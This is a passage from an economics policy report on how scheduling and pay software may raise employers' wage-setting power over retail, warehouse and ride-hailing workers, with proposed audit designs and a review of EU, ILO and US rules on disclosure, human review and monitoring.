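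Scheduling also matters more at some workplaces than at others. Gallino and Apaolaza (2026) analysed 280 million shifts at 20 retail chains and found that the best predictors of turnover, such as short rests or refused requests for time off, differed between sites.

### What predictable-scheduling laws changed

If short notice of schedules ties workers to an employer, longer notice should make it easier for them to leave or take a second job. Ten American jurisdictions have passed laws that usually require 14 days' notice and extra pay for late changes. Schneider and Harknett review nine evaluations of these laws.

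Seattle's scheduling law took effect in 2017. Researchers compared workers in Seattle with those at the same companies in other cities, using 1,942 survey responses from Seattle and 15,747 from elsewhere, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. The share with at least two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 11 percentage points, but almost half of Seattle's workers still had less, probably because many employers did not comply. Workers slept better, and fewer suffered material hardship.

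*Fair Workweek Laws in the U.S.* (Schneider, Harknett and Arbelaez, 2026) used survey data on 87,123 workers to study the laws in Seattle, Oregon, New York, Philadelphia and Chicago. The share of workers with two weeks' notice of their schedules rose by 13 percentage points, and the share who had closed the shop one night and opened it the next morning fell by 8 points. The study found no sign that employers cut wages or hours in response. But the laws had no detectable effect on the use of on-call shifts, the practice that most directly prevents people from working elsewhere.

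Kwon and Raman studied shift records from three large retailers. Advance notice of shifts increased by 35% in Chicago and by 6% in Philadelphia and Los Angeles, but workers' days and starting times were no more regular than before. A worker who knows her shifts two weeks ahead can arrange a job interview, but she cannot commit to regular shifts at a second job if her days keep changing. In Philadelphia the retailers also hired 12% fewer people without reducing total working time. This may be because fewer staff left, or because the retailers offered spare hours to existing staff first, as the law requires.

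Critics expected employers to respond to scheduling laws by offering less work. In Oregon, Gruber found no overall change in employment or hours, though men gained some work and women lost some. Pickens and Sojourner found no effect on the number of fast-food jobs in New York. Yelowitz estimated a 9-percentage-point increase in part-time work under four of the laws, but had to guess from people's home addresses and industries whether a law covered them.

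None of the nine evaluations includes quits, or how quits respond to pay, among its main outcomes. They provide evidence that these laws give people more notice, but they don't show whether the laws reduce employers' power over wages.

### Rewards for staying on one app

Platforms rarely assign shifts, so they keep drivers and couriers available with rewards, commonly a bonus for several trips in a row. Suppose a driver gets $9 extra for completing three consecutive trips and has finished two. Her app offers $10 for the next trip, while a rival offers $14 for a similar one. She would lose the bonus if she took the rival's trip, so she is choosing between $19 and $14. The first company could cut the fare to $6 and she would still earn more by staying.

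Queues and access tiers can also tie workers to one platform. A driver waiting in an app's airport queue may lose her place if she takes a rival's trip. On some platforms, couriers who complete many jobs or refuse few get earlier access to working slots or better offers. Like a weekly bonus, this discourages couriers from splitting their work between two apps.

These rewards make drivers less likely to switch during a streak, but they don't necessarily reduce η over a whole week. If both companies announce their bonuses in advance, drivers can compare the full packages and start with the better one. The companies then compete for sessions instead of single trips. This comparison works less well when drivers cannot predict how many trips they will get.

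A platform could test whether streak bonuses tie drivers to it by offering some drivers a $9 bonus for three consecutive trips and others an extra $3 on every trip, then cutting the basic fare by 5% for a random half of each group. If the cut led drivers with the streak bonus to move fewer trips to a rival than drivers with the per-trip bonus, the requirement that trips be consecutive would have lowered η, the elasticity of labor supply to the platform.

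### Lockouts in New York

In the summer of 2024, Uber and Lyft repeatedly locked drivers out of their apps in New York City, often for hours. Under the city's pay rules, minimum pay would rise the following year if drivers across both companies spent too small a share of their logged-in time carrying passengers. Locking out idle drivers raised that share because their waiting time no longer counted.

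Bloomberg reporters asked drivers for screenshots of lockouts. In about three weeks they received more than 7,300 from nearly 900 people, roughly 1% of the city's drivers, as one of the reporters recounts in GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*. Lockouts occurred at nearly every hour of the day, and more than 430 were near areas where high demand had pushed up fares. Uber locked drivers out 109 times during periods when it had guaranteed them access.

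The drivers volunteered, so the screenshots can prove that lockouts were widespread but not how much time or money the average driver lost. Uber told West Hawaii Today (2024) that drivers on average earned more and spent more time online than a year earlier. That comparison doesn't show what they would have earned without lockouts.

A lockout at one company sends drivers to the other app and gives them a good reason to keep both, so it does not tie them to the first company. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) describes how locked-out drivers can flood the rival's app, which gives the rival an incentive to lock drivers out too. Lyft said it started locking drivers out only after Uber did. Uber's market share was nearly three times Lyft's, according to the Press Herald, so Lyft could not have found work for many of Uber's drivers.

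Once both companies restrict access, each becomes a less reliable alternative to the other. In Caldwell and Oehlsen's research, drivers without access to Lyft responded less to Uber's pay, and a driver whom Lyft locks out for a few hours is in much the same position during that time. Lockouts could therefore lower η at both companies, although nobody seems to have measured this in New York.

The city responded in June 2025 with rules modelled partly on its scheduling law for shop workers. Companies must give drivers 72 hours' notice before restricting their access on a given day, and must let drivers who have logged in keep working for 16 hours. The fine is $500 per violation. But companies can cut off drivers without notice for refusing or cancelling too many trips, which could discourage people from running two apps at once.

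### How to measure the effect on η

None of these studies measured η before and after an employer adopted scheduling software. The effect might well depend on how the employer used it. An app that let staff swap shifts could free a cashier for an interview or a regular second job. Most of Mas and Pallais's applicants placed no value on making their own schedule, but a quarter would have given up at least 10% of their pay for it. Workers like that quarter could also find it harder to leave an employer that offered shift swaps if its rivals did not.

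A retail chain could test both possibilities by dividing its shops at random into three groups. One would keep its old scheduling system, another would use software that changed shifts at short notice, and the third would use the same software with two weeks' notice and free swaps. All three would need the same mix of day, evening and weekend work, so that the chain could separate the effects of unpredictable hours from those of unpopular ones.

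The chain would then raise pay by 5% at a random half of the shops in each group and track departures, applications and second jobs for at least a year. Suppose the raise reduced monthly departures from 8 to 6.4 per 100 workers under the old system, but only from 10 to 9 where shifts changed at short notice. The software would have made more people leave, but a 1% raise would reduce departures by 2% instead of 4%. If applications had also become less responsive to pay, the chain would have gained monopsony power despite higher turnover.

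## How an audit could detect a rise in wage-setting power

Pay can fall after an employer adopts management software because η has fallen, because the employer now tailors its offers, because it no longer has to pay as much to secure effort, or because business is bad. Pay records alone cannot separate these causes. An auditor has to measure four things, and each needs its own test:

| What to measure | Test | Data |
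|---|---|---|
| η | Raise pay for some workers at random, before and after the software arrives, and compare quits | Pay, quits and applications, with and without the software |
| Markdown | Compare pay with what an extra hour of work brings in | Revenue, hours, other costs, wages and benefits |
| Personalised pay | Compare offers for the same job at the same moment, and check whether past refusals predict later offers | Every offer, including refused ones |
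| Efficiency-wage premium | Find out how many slackers the employer catches and what the effort costs workers | Independent checks of work, and workers' choices between jobs |

### Quits before and after the software arrives

Suppose a chain of warehouses raises pay by 5% at a random half of its sites. Each month, 10% of workers quit at the sites without the raise and 9% quit at the sites with it. The raise has cut quits by a tenth, so the quit elasticity is 2. The chain then installs tracking software and repeats the experiment, but this time the raise cuts quits only to 9.5%.

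| | Before the software | After |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly quits without the raise | 10% | 10% |
| Monthly quits with the raise | 9% | 9.5% |
| Quit elasticity | 2 | 1 |
| η, by doubling | 4 | 2 |
| Most profitable wage if an hour brings in $24 | $19.20 | $16 |

The table doubles the quit elasticity because this experiment does not count the recruits that a raise attracts. Caldwell and colleagues explain that doubling requires a workforce that is neither growing nor shrinking and elasticities that are the same at every wage. Recruitment also has to respond to pay as strongly as quits do, and it doesn't always. In the study of London's living-wage rules, the elasticity was 3 for recruitment and about 1.6 for departures. These add up to 4.6, whereas doubling the departure elasticity would have given 3.2.

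If the software halved the response of quits but left the response of recruitment at 2, η would fall to 3 and the predicted wage to $18. An auditor should therefore count applications too.

The predicted wages also depend on the basic markdown rule. They assume that an hour of work still brings in $24, that everyone gets the same wage, and that the employer's only concern is to attract and keep staff. With a legal minimum of $19, the wage would fall by just 20 cents even if η halved.

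Some warehouses should go without the software until the experiment is over. If local unemployment rose during the year, workers at all the warehouses might become slower to leave, and an auditor who compared only before and after would wrongly attribute the change to the software. If η fell from 4 to 3 at the warehouses without the software, only the part of the fall beyond 1 at the other warehouses would be evidence that the software had increased the employer's power to set wages.

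Effects this small are also hard to detect. By a standard sampling calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, an auditor would need about 9,000 workers with the raise and 9,000 without it, followed for a year before the software was introduced and a year after. Differences between warehouses would increase these numbers, as would the comparison group. With a 10% raise, the auditor would need about a quarter as many workers. Only a very large employer, or several employers together, could run such a test.

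A change in turnover can mislead an auditor who measures workforce size instead of quits. Caldwell and colleagues cite a result from Bassier and Manning that short-run η equals the quit rate times long-run η. If long-run η is 5 and software raises annual quits from 20% to 30% of staff, first-year η rises from 1 to 1.5. An auditor who tracked workforce size for a year would think the employer had lost power, although long-run η had not changed. Measuring the percentage change in quits avoids this error.

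Few employers will set pay at random, but pay sometimes varies by accident. A national retailer used a formula that gave noticeably different raises to nearly identical workers, and researchers who compared these workers estimated an η of about 4.6. They had to allow for workers who left because a colleague in the same shop had received more. Raising pay for whole sites, as in the warehouse example, largely avoids that problem. Site managers may still respond to a raise by cutting perks or becoming choosier about recruits, so an auditor needs records of perks and hiring standards.

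An auditor without an employer's help can ask workers to choose between hypothetical jobs at different wages. Mas and Pallais found that such surveys gave elasticities consistent with those from their field experiment. Surveys can also ask how people would respond over a month or over several years. But the auditor would need a survey from before the employer adopted the software, and it is usually too late to run one by the time anyone complains.

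### Measuring the markdown and the effort premium

To measure the markdown, an auditor has to know what an extra hour of work brings in. A shop could schedule one more hour of work on randomly chosen days. If that added $60 to sales and the goods cost $36, the hour would bring in $24. If the shop paid $17 in wages and $2 in benefits, the markdown would be $5.

Most researchers have only company accounts, so they estimate workers' marginal revenue product with a statistical model of production. One such study estimated that American manufacturing wages were 65% of marginal revenue product on average. Many of these estimates are quite sensitive to modelling choices and measurement error, according to a 2026 survey by Fernald and co-authors, cited by Caldwell and colleagues. For platforms, a rough substitute for marginal revenue product is income per hour of driving, which Binns and colleagues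 calculated for Uber. It is rough because it does not subtract Uber's other costs.

Even an exact measure of the markdown is not enough to work out η. Suppose half of a firm's staff bring in $28 an hour and have an η of 3, while the other half bring in $20 and have an η of 1, and the firm has to pay them all the same wage. On average they bring in $24 and have an η of 2, so the wage under the basic rule would be $16. The most profitable wage is $17.33, because the more productive workers are also more willing to leave. An auditor who worked backwards from the markdown would estimate an η of 2.6 instead of 2.

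The efficiency-wage premium is the cost of effort divided by the chance of catching a slacker. To estimate that chance, an auditor could inspect a random sample of work by hand and calculate what share of the slackers in it the employer had also caught. The cost of effort is harder to observe, but the auditor could estimate it by having workers choose between a slower job and a faster one at various wages, much as Mas and Pallais had applicants choose between schedules. If effort costs $2 an hour and the software raises the share of slackers caught from a quarter to a half, the premium falls from $8 to $4.

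When the employer can tell which applicants would slack, the wage falls under the earlier formula by $4 divided by 1 + η, or 80 cents if η is 4. If pay fell by $2, the auditor would have to look for another cause for the remaining $1.20. The auditor should measure the cost of effort again after the employer adopts the software, since a faster pace would raise it.

### Testing for personalised pay

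The simplest test for personalised pay compares the pay offered to two workers for the same job at the same moment. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) applied this method to passengers, who can request the same ride at the same time whenever they like. It is harder to apply to drivers, because they have to wait for offers and the app may send each trip to only one driver at a time.

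An auditor could also test whether drivers who refuse offers get better ones later. Ordinary records could mislead here, because drivers who refuse many offers may simply work in districts with more valuable trips. To avoid this problem, the auditor could recruit several hundred drivers in one city and tell a random half to refuse every offer below a certain rate per mile for two weeks, while the other half accept nearly everything. Both groups would then follow identical instructions for another two weeks and log every offer. If the first group was now offered an average of $10.60 for comparable trips and the second $10, and chance could not explain the gap, the platform would be using refusals to set pay.

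The auditor would have to compensate drivers for the trips they turned down, and some drivers might lose access to the app for refusing too many. Even if the offers were equal, the platform could still base offers on other data, such as drivers' hours. It could also reward refusals with shorter waits, so the log should include waiting times.

Records of accepted jobs cannot replace a log of offers. Only one driver completes each trip, so these records contain one price per trip and no offers to other drivers for comparison. Averages can also hide personalised pay. Suppose one driver receives offers of $8, $10 and $12 for three similar trips and takes only the last, while another receives $12 each time and accepts all three. Both average $12 a trip in the records, although the first driver's offers averaged $10.

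### What each source of data can show

Auditors can get records from workers, build a copy of the software, or obtain the company's own files. None of these reveals what effort costs workers, which takes a survey. For the other three measurements, the sources differ a great deal:

| Source | η | Markdown | Personalised pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal access requests | Usually too few workers | Pay and some fares, but not other costs | Only if the files include refused offers |
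| Worker data pools | Usually too few workers | Pay and some fares, but not other costs | Only if workers can record offers |
| Researcher-built replicas | No | No | Weak evidence at best |
| Compelled company records | Yes, if pay varied by chance | Yes | Yes |

Legal access requests give researchers data straight from the company's systems, but companies can be slow or selective. Fortune (2020) quotes a British drivers' union saying Uber "always blocks the process" and rejects any collective approach, while Uber said its privacy team worked hard to provide data. In Swissinfo's *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, a former driver from near Lille says Uber denied or only partly met his requests. He then turned to PersonalData.IO, a Geneva association that helps platform workers obtain their data.

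Auditors also have to interpret the files they obtain. Worker Info Exchange typically received 40 to 45 files for each driver, and Binns and colleagues had to match payments to trips by time because the files had no trip number. In February 2022 the field that had contained the passenger's fare began to show something else, and the separate record of Uber's commission disappeared. An auditor who assumed the field still showed the fare would have calculated a change in Uber's share that never happened. The researchers checked the fares with drivers, but they could not recover the missing year.

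Relying on volunteers can distort the results even when their records are complete and accurate. Suppose pay rises by 10% for half of all drivers and falls by 10% for the other half, and the drivers whose pay fell are three times as likely to share their records. The sample will show an average fall of 5%, although average pay has not changed. People who have left the platform are also less likely to volunteer, which is a serious problem for any test that depends on quits.

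### Pooling workers' records

The Workers' Algorithmic Observatory, a group at Princeton and Penn State, collects trip records from drivers through a tool called FairFare. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues built it with a drivers' union in Colorado (*FairFare*, 2025). Union members first wanted to investigate misleading offers and bonuses. That would have required drivers to screenshot each offer before it expired, usually within 15 to 30 seconds and often while driving, so the researchers decided to measure Uber's take rate instead.

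They then proposed a sign in the car asking passengers to enter their fare, but drivers feared losing their accounts if passengers complained. The final version uses Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves a driver's records once the driver links an account. This method is much easier than a legal request, but it makes the audit rely on an outside company. The audit also had to leave out Lyft because Argyle's Lyft data did not show what passengers had paid.

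The first 45 drivers supplied 76,625 trips from 2017 to 2024. Uber's take rate on these trips peaked at about 44% around 2021 and 2022, then fell to about 24% in 2024. In Sherman's long series for one driver, it rose instead, to 42% by the end of 2024. The drivers, places and definitions all differed, and any of these differences could have contributed to the gap. Calacci and colleagues excluded trips on which Uber lost money, but that raises their average take rate, so it cannot explain why their figure is lower.

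They also could not compare pay before and after upfront pricing, because they did not know when Uber introduced it in each area. Uber says on its website that it may test features and prices in ways it does not describe, so drivers in two cities may be working under different systems in the same week. Princeton CITP's *Revolutionizing Rideshare* reports that the pool has since grown to more than 800 drivers and 800,000 rides. More volunteers will make the estimates more precise, but they will not supply the missing dates or make the sample random.

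### Copying the software

Researchers without a company's software can try to imitate it. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used public records of about 81 million ride-hailing trips in Chicago to build a model that predicts a fare from distance, duration, time and place. The model explained 70% of the variation in fares, with a typical error of $5.35.

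That may be good enough to compare ride-hailing with taxis, which was the model's purpose, but it would be a poor test for personalised pay. The model predicts what passengers pay, and drivers' offers no longer follow passengers' fares. Even with a similar model of offers, an unexplained 60 cents in a driver's offer could come from, for example, a traffic jam, a local experiment or something Uber knew about that driver. Liu and colleagues say that missing data kept them from separating discrimination from other causes. A model that copies the company's formula also goes out of date when the company changes it.

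### Company records

Only the company has every offer, every refusal and a record of when its software changed. It may also have run pay experiments, which would let an auditor estimate η for past years without a new trial. For ordinary employers, Negrón argues in a memo for the Federation of American Scientists that regulators need the "decision trail" behind a paycheck, which includes the data that went in, the rule or threshold the system applied, any edits or deductions, and who approved them. This record would help an auditor date a change and distinguish a new pay rule from a manager's correction.

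Companies may hand over less than this, or hand it over late. In a case about Uber's subscription service, a federal magistrate judge said the company had been in "nonstop violation" of a deadline to give data to the Federal Trade Commission, according to Law360's *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*. Companies can also stop publishing data that they used to disclose voluntarily. NELP's *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates* (2025) notes that Uber used to report its global take rate every quarter but left it out from the first quarter of 2025.

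A company that chooses the sample can also mislead an auditor without falsifying anything. Suppose η has fallen from 4 to 2 in ten cities and stayed at 4 in ten others. If the company supplies records only from the second ten, the audit will find no change. The auditor should get a full list of cities and dates and draw the sample at random. The auditor can also check the company's files against records that workers have collected, even if those workers are unrepresentative, because every one of their trips should appear in the files with the same pay.

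### Trade secrets and workers' privacy

An auditor can test for personalised pay without reading any code. This matters because companies may object that an audit would expose their pricing methods to rivals. Privacy International's *Allow workers, their representatives and public interest groups to test* suggests giving outsiders access to a separate test version of the software. An auditor could enter the same trip twice and change only the driver's record of refusals. If the offer fell from $12 to $10 for the driver who rarely refused, the software would be personalising pay.

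The worry about rivals is reasonable, because someone who could enter millions of trips might work out much of the formula. Privacy International would accept a version open only to workers' representatives or recognised researchers, possibly under licence. Limiting the number of tests and delaying publication would reduce the risk further. The auditor would also have to check the test version against real offers, in case the company used a different version with its drivers. This method cannot measure η, because no real workers respond to the test offers.

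Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* also asks companies to publish a register of the software they use to manage workers, including how much each input matters. If a register showed that refusals strongly influenced offers, an auditor would know what to test first. A company might object that workers would then game the system by refusing more often. They probably would, but if the system pays less to people who accept readily, secrecy protects the company more from its own drivers than from its rivals.

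Workers' privacy is a stronger objection. Trip records show where and when people work, which can identify them, and a platform might retaliate against drivers who join an audit. FairFare stores names and contact details separately from trips and lets drivers delete their data, but a court could still order it to reveal who contributed. For the Oxford study, Binns and colleagues removed names and replaced each driver's number with a code that only the driver or Worker Info Exchange could trace.

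Most of the tests need little personal information. To estimate η, an auditor needs each worker's site, pay and leaving date, but not their name or movements. The refusal test has to follow each driver over time, but it can identify drivers by a permanent code and use their distance to the passenger instead of their exact location. Volunteers can decide whether to accept the remaining privacy risk, but workers whose records a regulator demands from the company usually cannot. Auditors who use those records should therefore analyse them on a secure system and publish results only for groups large enough that no one can be identified.

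## Rules on disclosure, human review and monitoring

Companies hold most of the data an auditor would need, and few will hand it over voluntarily. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have passed rules that require employers to explain their software, put a person in charge of some decisions, or limit monitoring. These rules don't set wages, but they could reveal an employer's wage-setting power, or limit it by making it easier for workers to leave or harder for the employer to use what it knows about them.

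### What European platforms must disclose

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets the broadest disclosure duties. It covers companies that organise work through an app or website at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. This includes ride-hailing and food delivery companies but not ordinary shops or warehouses. Most of the directive's rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

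Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers what kinds of decisions its software makes or supports, including those on the price of individual jobs. It must also list the main parameters, their relative importance, and how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences the result. A platform that offered less pay to drivers who rarely refused trips would have to disclose this, at least if acceptance history was one of its main parameters.

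An auditor would then know which factors to test, but not how much each one affects pay. A platform could truthfully rank distance first, demand second and acceptance history third, whether acceptance history changed pay by 1% or by 10%. To measure the effect, an auditor needs the offers, including those workers refused, and Article 9 does not require platforms to release them.

Disclosure might limit personalised pay even without an audit. As in the earlier two-day example, drivers who know that the platform learns from refusals have a reason to refuse more often, if they can afford to.

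Platforms must also describe changes that affect working conditions before introducing them. These notices could give auditors in Europe start dates for the changes, which Calacci and colleagues lacked in the United States. However, the directive does not specify whether a two-week pricing experiment in one city counts as a change.

Authorities and representatives can ask for the average hours and income of people who work regularly through a platform. It is unclear from the text whether hours include waiting time. Whether waiting was counted made a large difference to hourly pay in the British Uber records. Platforms must also report how many people work for them, but not how many quit. A platform with 10,000 couriers in both January and July may have lost 3,000 and recruited 3,000 in between, so headcounts are of little use for estimating η.

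### Taking ratings to a rival

The directive gives workers a right to take their data with them, including ratings and reviews, or to have the platform send it directly to someone else. This could make it easier to pool records for an audit, and it could also raise η. Suppose a courier's good ratings get her jobs that pay €2 an hour more than a newcomer's. If a rival treats her as a newcomer, her current platform can cut her pay by almost €2 an hour before she would gain by moving. A much smaller cut would be enough to make moving worthwhile if the rival honoured her ratings. But the directive does not oblige rivals to honour imported ratings, so the right may have little effect on its own.

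Article 7 bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state, collecting data when a person is neither offering nor performing platform work, and using data to infer traits such as health or migration status. A platform therefore cannot use software to guess that someone is a recent migrant with few other options and offer them less for that reason. But it can still record which offers each worker accepts, and those records are enough to estimate a reservation wage.

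### Human review of automated decisions

Only a person may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, or make an equally harmful decision, but software can still set pay. Workers have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. For the more serious ones, they can also request a review and must receive a written reply within two weeks. This part of the directive excludes some self-employed people whom a separate EU regulation treats as business users of a platform.

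Human review is poorly suited to small differences in pay. A driver offered €10 instead of €10.60 has little reason to spend half an hour contesting the offer, although the same difference on 2,000 trips would cost the driver €1,200. A reviewer who looked at only one trip could not tell whether the driver's past refusals had affected the offer. Representatives can request reviews for many drivers, which might reveal a pattern. But a platform only has to correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights, and a low offer does not necessarily do that.

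Human review may matter more for dismissals. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*).

Wrongful dismissals raise the efficiency-wage premium, as in the warehouse example. The premium equals the cost of effort divided by the gap between slackers' and hard workers' chances of dismissal. If effort costs $2 an hour and the employer dismisses 80% of slackers and 20% of hard workers, the premium is $3.33. Reviewers who cleared every hard worker would lower it to $2.50. If they also cleared half the slackers facing dismissal, it would rise to $5. Review would make hard workers' jobs safer in both cases, but wages could rise or fall.

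### What representatives can find out

Platforms must give workers' representatives detailed information about their systems and consult them before introducing or substantially changing those systems, but the representatives cannot veto the software. They can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable costs. An expert could design the tests in the previous section, but the directive does not expressly entitle experts to a log of every offer.

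These consultation rights belong to representatives of employees. Representatives of self-employed workers have fewer rights, mainly ones that protect personal data, so a driver's legal status affects how much anyone can find out. The directive therefore also makes employment easier to prove. Where the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

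Platforms must also let workers communicate privately with each other, and may not monitor their conversations. Drivers could use this to compare offers. In the village labour markets mentioned earlier, people accepted lower wages when others could not hear the offer, so this modest duty might raise pay more than disclosing a long list of parameters would.

Courts have the strongest tool, since in a case under the directive they can order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. This could include offers, fares, costs and the dates workers left, if they bear on the case. Data protection authorities can fine platforms that break the rules on algorithmic management up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is the EU's usual limit for serious privacy violations.

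### Few states met the deadline

Only four EU countries wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had implemented parts of the directive. *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026) describes a draft under which the main Czech provisions should take effect on 1 January 2027.

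Larger countries are further behind. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight states that had not published a draft, including Germany. France was still drafting its law. Germany's Bundesrat, which represents the regional governments, had urged the federal government to produce a bill. The Bundesrat also suggested requiring food-delivery platforms to employ couriers directly (Bronowicka and Kocher, *Employees without Employers*, 2026). The directive already requires states to give workers hired through intermediaries the same protection as those hired directly.

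A directive binds governments, so workers in a country that has not implemented it usually cannot enforce it against a private company. They can still use general data protection law, under which the Dutch regulator fined Uber in August over automated deactivations. The European Commission can take countries that miss the deadline to court, and in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delays in implementing a different directive. On deadline day the Commission urged states to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It is too early for evidence on how the directive affects pay.

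### The convention on platform work

On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference, the annual meeting of the UN's International Labour Organization (ILO), adopted Convention No. 193. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The National Law Review reports that the American and New Zealand governments voted against it, while Britain and India abstained.

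The convention is not in force. It needs at least two ratifications, according to Acento's *OIT aprueba histórico convenio que garantiza derechos a trabajadores de plataformas digitales*, and will bind only the countries that ratify it. No country appears to have ratified it yet. BWI's *Mauritius* reports that unions in Mauritius were still lobbying their labour minister to ratify it in September.

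The convention's protections cover self-employed workers too. In *Making Gig Work Pay*, Subasinghe explains that platforms would have to give workers accurate information about their pay and disclose how far automated systems affect working conditions. He argues that workers could then spot different pay for identical work, which would discourage platforms from personalising pay. That seems optimistic, because a driver who understands her own offer still cannot see anyone else's. Subasinghe, the legal director of an international transport workers' federation, also reads the convention's data rules as grounds for banning the use of behavioural data to set individual pay. Governments may read those rules more narrowly. The ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* emphasises that governments have a "significant degree of flexibility" in implementing the convention.

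### Employers that are not platforms

Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that a warehouse worker may need an explanation of an automated decision as much as a courier does. It suggests that courts could draw on the convention in cases outside platform work.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, covers employers beyond platforms. It treats AI as high-risk if employers use it to recruit, to decide on terms of work, promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate workers. Employers will have to tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, have competent people oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Workers significantly harmed by a decision will be able to ask what part the system played. These duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them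 to 2 December 2027. The Act's ban on using AI to infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

The Act would add little to a wage audit. It does not apply to software that only follows rules written by people, which includes many rota programs and scanners that count parcels. The logs would help a regulator investigate individual decisions, but six months of logs is too little to compare pay and quits for a year before and after a change. The Act also doesn't require employers to publish wages, departures or how much revenue an hour of work brings in.

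Some national laws give workers' representatives stronger rights. Since 2021, Spanish employers of all kinds have had to tell works councils the parameters and rules behind algorithms that affect working conditions. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, to introduce technology that can monitor staff. A German works council could therefore demand a pay guarantee or a trial at a few sites before accepting new software.

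### Limits on warehouse monitoring

California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in 2022. Large warehouse employers must give workers a written description of each quota and of any punishment for missing it. They cannot enforce a quota that prevents workers from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. Workers who believe a quota did this can request their own work-speed records for the previous 90 days. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon have passed quota laws too. New York's also lets workers see combined speed data for similar employees at the same site.

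In 2024 California's labour commissioner fined Amazon about $5.9 million for failing to give workers at two warehouses written notice of their quotas. Amazon appealed and said it did not use fixed quotas. The dispute exposes a weakness in laws that require such notice, because an employer can pressure workers by comparing them with each other, without setting a number in advance.

Quota records could show whether a warehouse has demanded more effort for the same wage, which can't be seen from payroll records alone. They would not show what share of slackers the employer catches or how workers respond to a raise, so an auditor could not estimate the efficiency-wage premium or η from them.

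In December 2023, the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over its monitoring of workers. The company's scanners recorded when a worker put away an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, and when a scanner was inactive for as little as a minute. The CNIL considered these measures so precise that workers might have to justify every short pause. It also objected to the company keeping detailed records on each worker for 31 days. Amazon disputed the findings and appealed to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

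The case concerned privacy, but limits of this kind could affect pay. In the earlier audit example, if they cut the share of slackers the employer caught from a half back to a quarter, the wage would rise by $1.33 at an η of 2, though the employer would hire fewer people. Nobody seems to have measured whether pay at Amazon's French warehouses changed. Stricter limits on keeping records would make such a study harder, because an auditor needs to compare effort over months. Anonymous or combined records could reduce this conflict between privacy and auditing.

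### American bills on automated decisions

In 2025 California's legislature passed SB 7, the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems and stopped them from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss anyone. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that its notice requirements were unfocused and would cover harmless tools. The bill's sponsor introduced a new version, SB 947, in 2026.

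Privacy rules that California's data regulator had already adopted cover some of the same issues. From 1 January 2027, businesses above certain size thresholds must tell people before using software to make significant decisions about them, including decisions about pay and the allocation of work. They must also explain on request how the software reached a decision, though they can withhold trade secrets. The rules apply only if the software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so an employer whose managers genuinely review its pay recommendations could fall outside them.

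Other states have focused on discrimination and hiring. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline. It also forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate. Colorado's new AI hiring law is expected to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to a news summary that accompanies Subasinghe's article. Laws against discrimination would not stop an employer from paying less to everyone who has few other job options, unless those workers disproportionately belonged to a protected group.

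### How New York City's audit law failed

New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers hiring algorithms, since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

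The 373 employers with missing reports did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies. Outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without a report has no such tool, thinks the law does not apply, or is ignoring it.

New York City mostly waited for complaints and received only two in two years, according to a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller. Candidates who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. City officials checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, but the Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17.

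A wage-power audit law designed the same way would probably fail too. To avoid this, the law would have to make employers register their pay and monitoring software and the dates they introduced it, and let a regulator choose whom to audit. It would also have to specify the right measurements. New York's audits compare how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races. An app could pass a similar audit by paying men and women the same on average, even if it paid every worker the least he or she would accept.

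### Union contracts

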